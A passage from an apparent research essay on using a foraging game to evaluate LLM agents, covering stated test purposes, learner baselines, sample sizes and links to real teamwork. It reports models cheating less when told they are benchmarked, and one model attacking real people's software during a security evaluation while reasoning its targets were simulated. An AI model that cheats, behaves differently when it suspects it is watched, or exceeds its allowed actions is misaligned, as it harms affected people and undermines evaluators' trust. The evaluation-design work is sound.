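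A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative, seems to conflict with that result. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. Cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The two results may be compatible, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, and newer models may be more sensitive to such hints.

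A foraging test should therefore vary its stated purpose. Some prompts would mention no test, some would describe a test of how efficiently agents gather food, and others would describe a test of how fairly agents treat one another. If the slope stays at one while the height of the line changes with the stated purpose, the lean mostly reflects the agents' guesses about what the tester wants.

Suspecting a test doesn't excuse a model's bad behaviour, however. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security evaluation. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons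 that nothing is real. In a foraging game, that advice applies more to unprovoked violence than to watching, which the rules allow and a selfish player should often choose.

### Seeds without hunger, learning without evolution

An LLM agent's energy is only a number in its prompt, and the agent loses nothing that we know it cares about when that number reaches zero, so results from the game can't support claims about a survival drive. The basic test doesn't need such claims, because it measures how an agent pursues an assigned goal when it can do so at others' expense, and people who deploy agents assign them goals all the time. It is a bigger problem if a model ignores the score, because its line could then be flat even though it understood the game. A tester could check for this by giving a lone agent a choice between 6 seeds and 8. Making the food useful would also help, for example by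 letting agents use it up to generate text, as Hansen and colleagues did.

The theory also assumes that animals' decision rules lead to the same outcomes as natural selection on fixed types, which biologists call the behavioural gambit. Afshar and Giraldeau's simulated learners support this assumption, but a prompted model learns differently and may not reach the same mix. The formula is therefore a benchmark for language models, and a group of models whose mix differs from it does not refute the theory.

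The tester should run simple learners through the same program first. If foragers that repeat whatever has yielded the most can't reach a slope of one within 30 rounds, the game is too short or the program has a fault, and the language models' failures are not evidence about the models. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, made a similar comparison in a simulated river basin and found that farmers following fixed rules produced strikingly different collective behaviour from farmers run by language models.

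Shi and colleagues also report that changing the payoffs steered behaviour more effectively than system prompts did. However, in the version with changed payoffs, a standard equilibrium solver chose the farmers' actions, so the finding provides little evidence about whether language models themselves would respond to incentives in a payoff-based test.

### From the game to real work

A model that searches generously in a foraging game may still leave the work to others in a real team. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns that traditional evaluations may not correlate well with behaviour in deployment. It instead tests a new model on real conversations with identifying details removed. That works for chat, but there may be fewer records of several agents sharing a budget. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as one approach, alongside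 monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. A foraging game could at most be one of the fixed tests.

Kumar and colleagues found that play in simple games predicted the quality of later team reports, so it is plausible that play in a foraging game would also predict later behaviour, but this would need its own evidence. A tester could give teams of agents a programming project with a shared budget, where each agent can either investigate a fault or wait for a teammate's notes. The tester would write down beforehand the prediction that models that tend to watch others in the game also wait more in the project, even after controlling for general ability.

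The sample size in that comparison is the number of models, so running each model more times can't make up for testing too few. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent power takes about 30 models, and a correlation of 0.4 takes about 47. These should come from many companies. Developers replace their models every few months. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* presents a battery of 38 games designed so that others can rerun it on each new generation. A foraging test would need the same arrangement, with some of its wordings kept private so that later models can't learn them in training.
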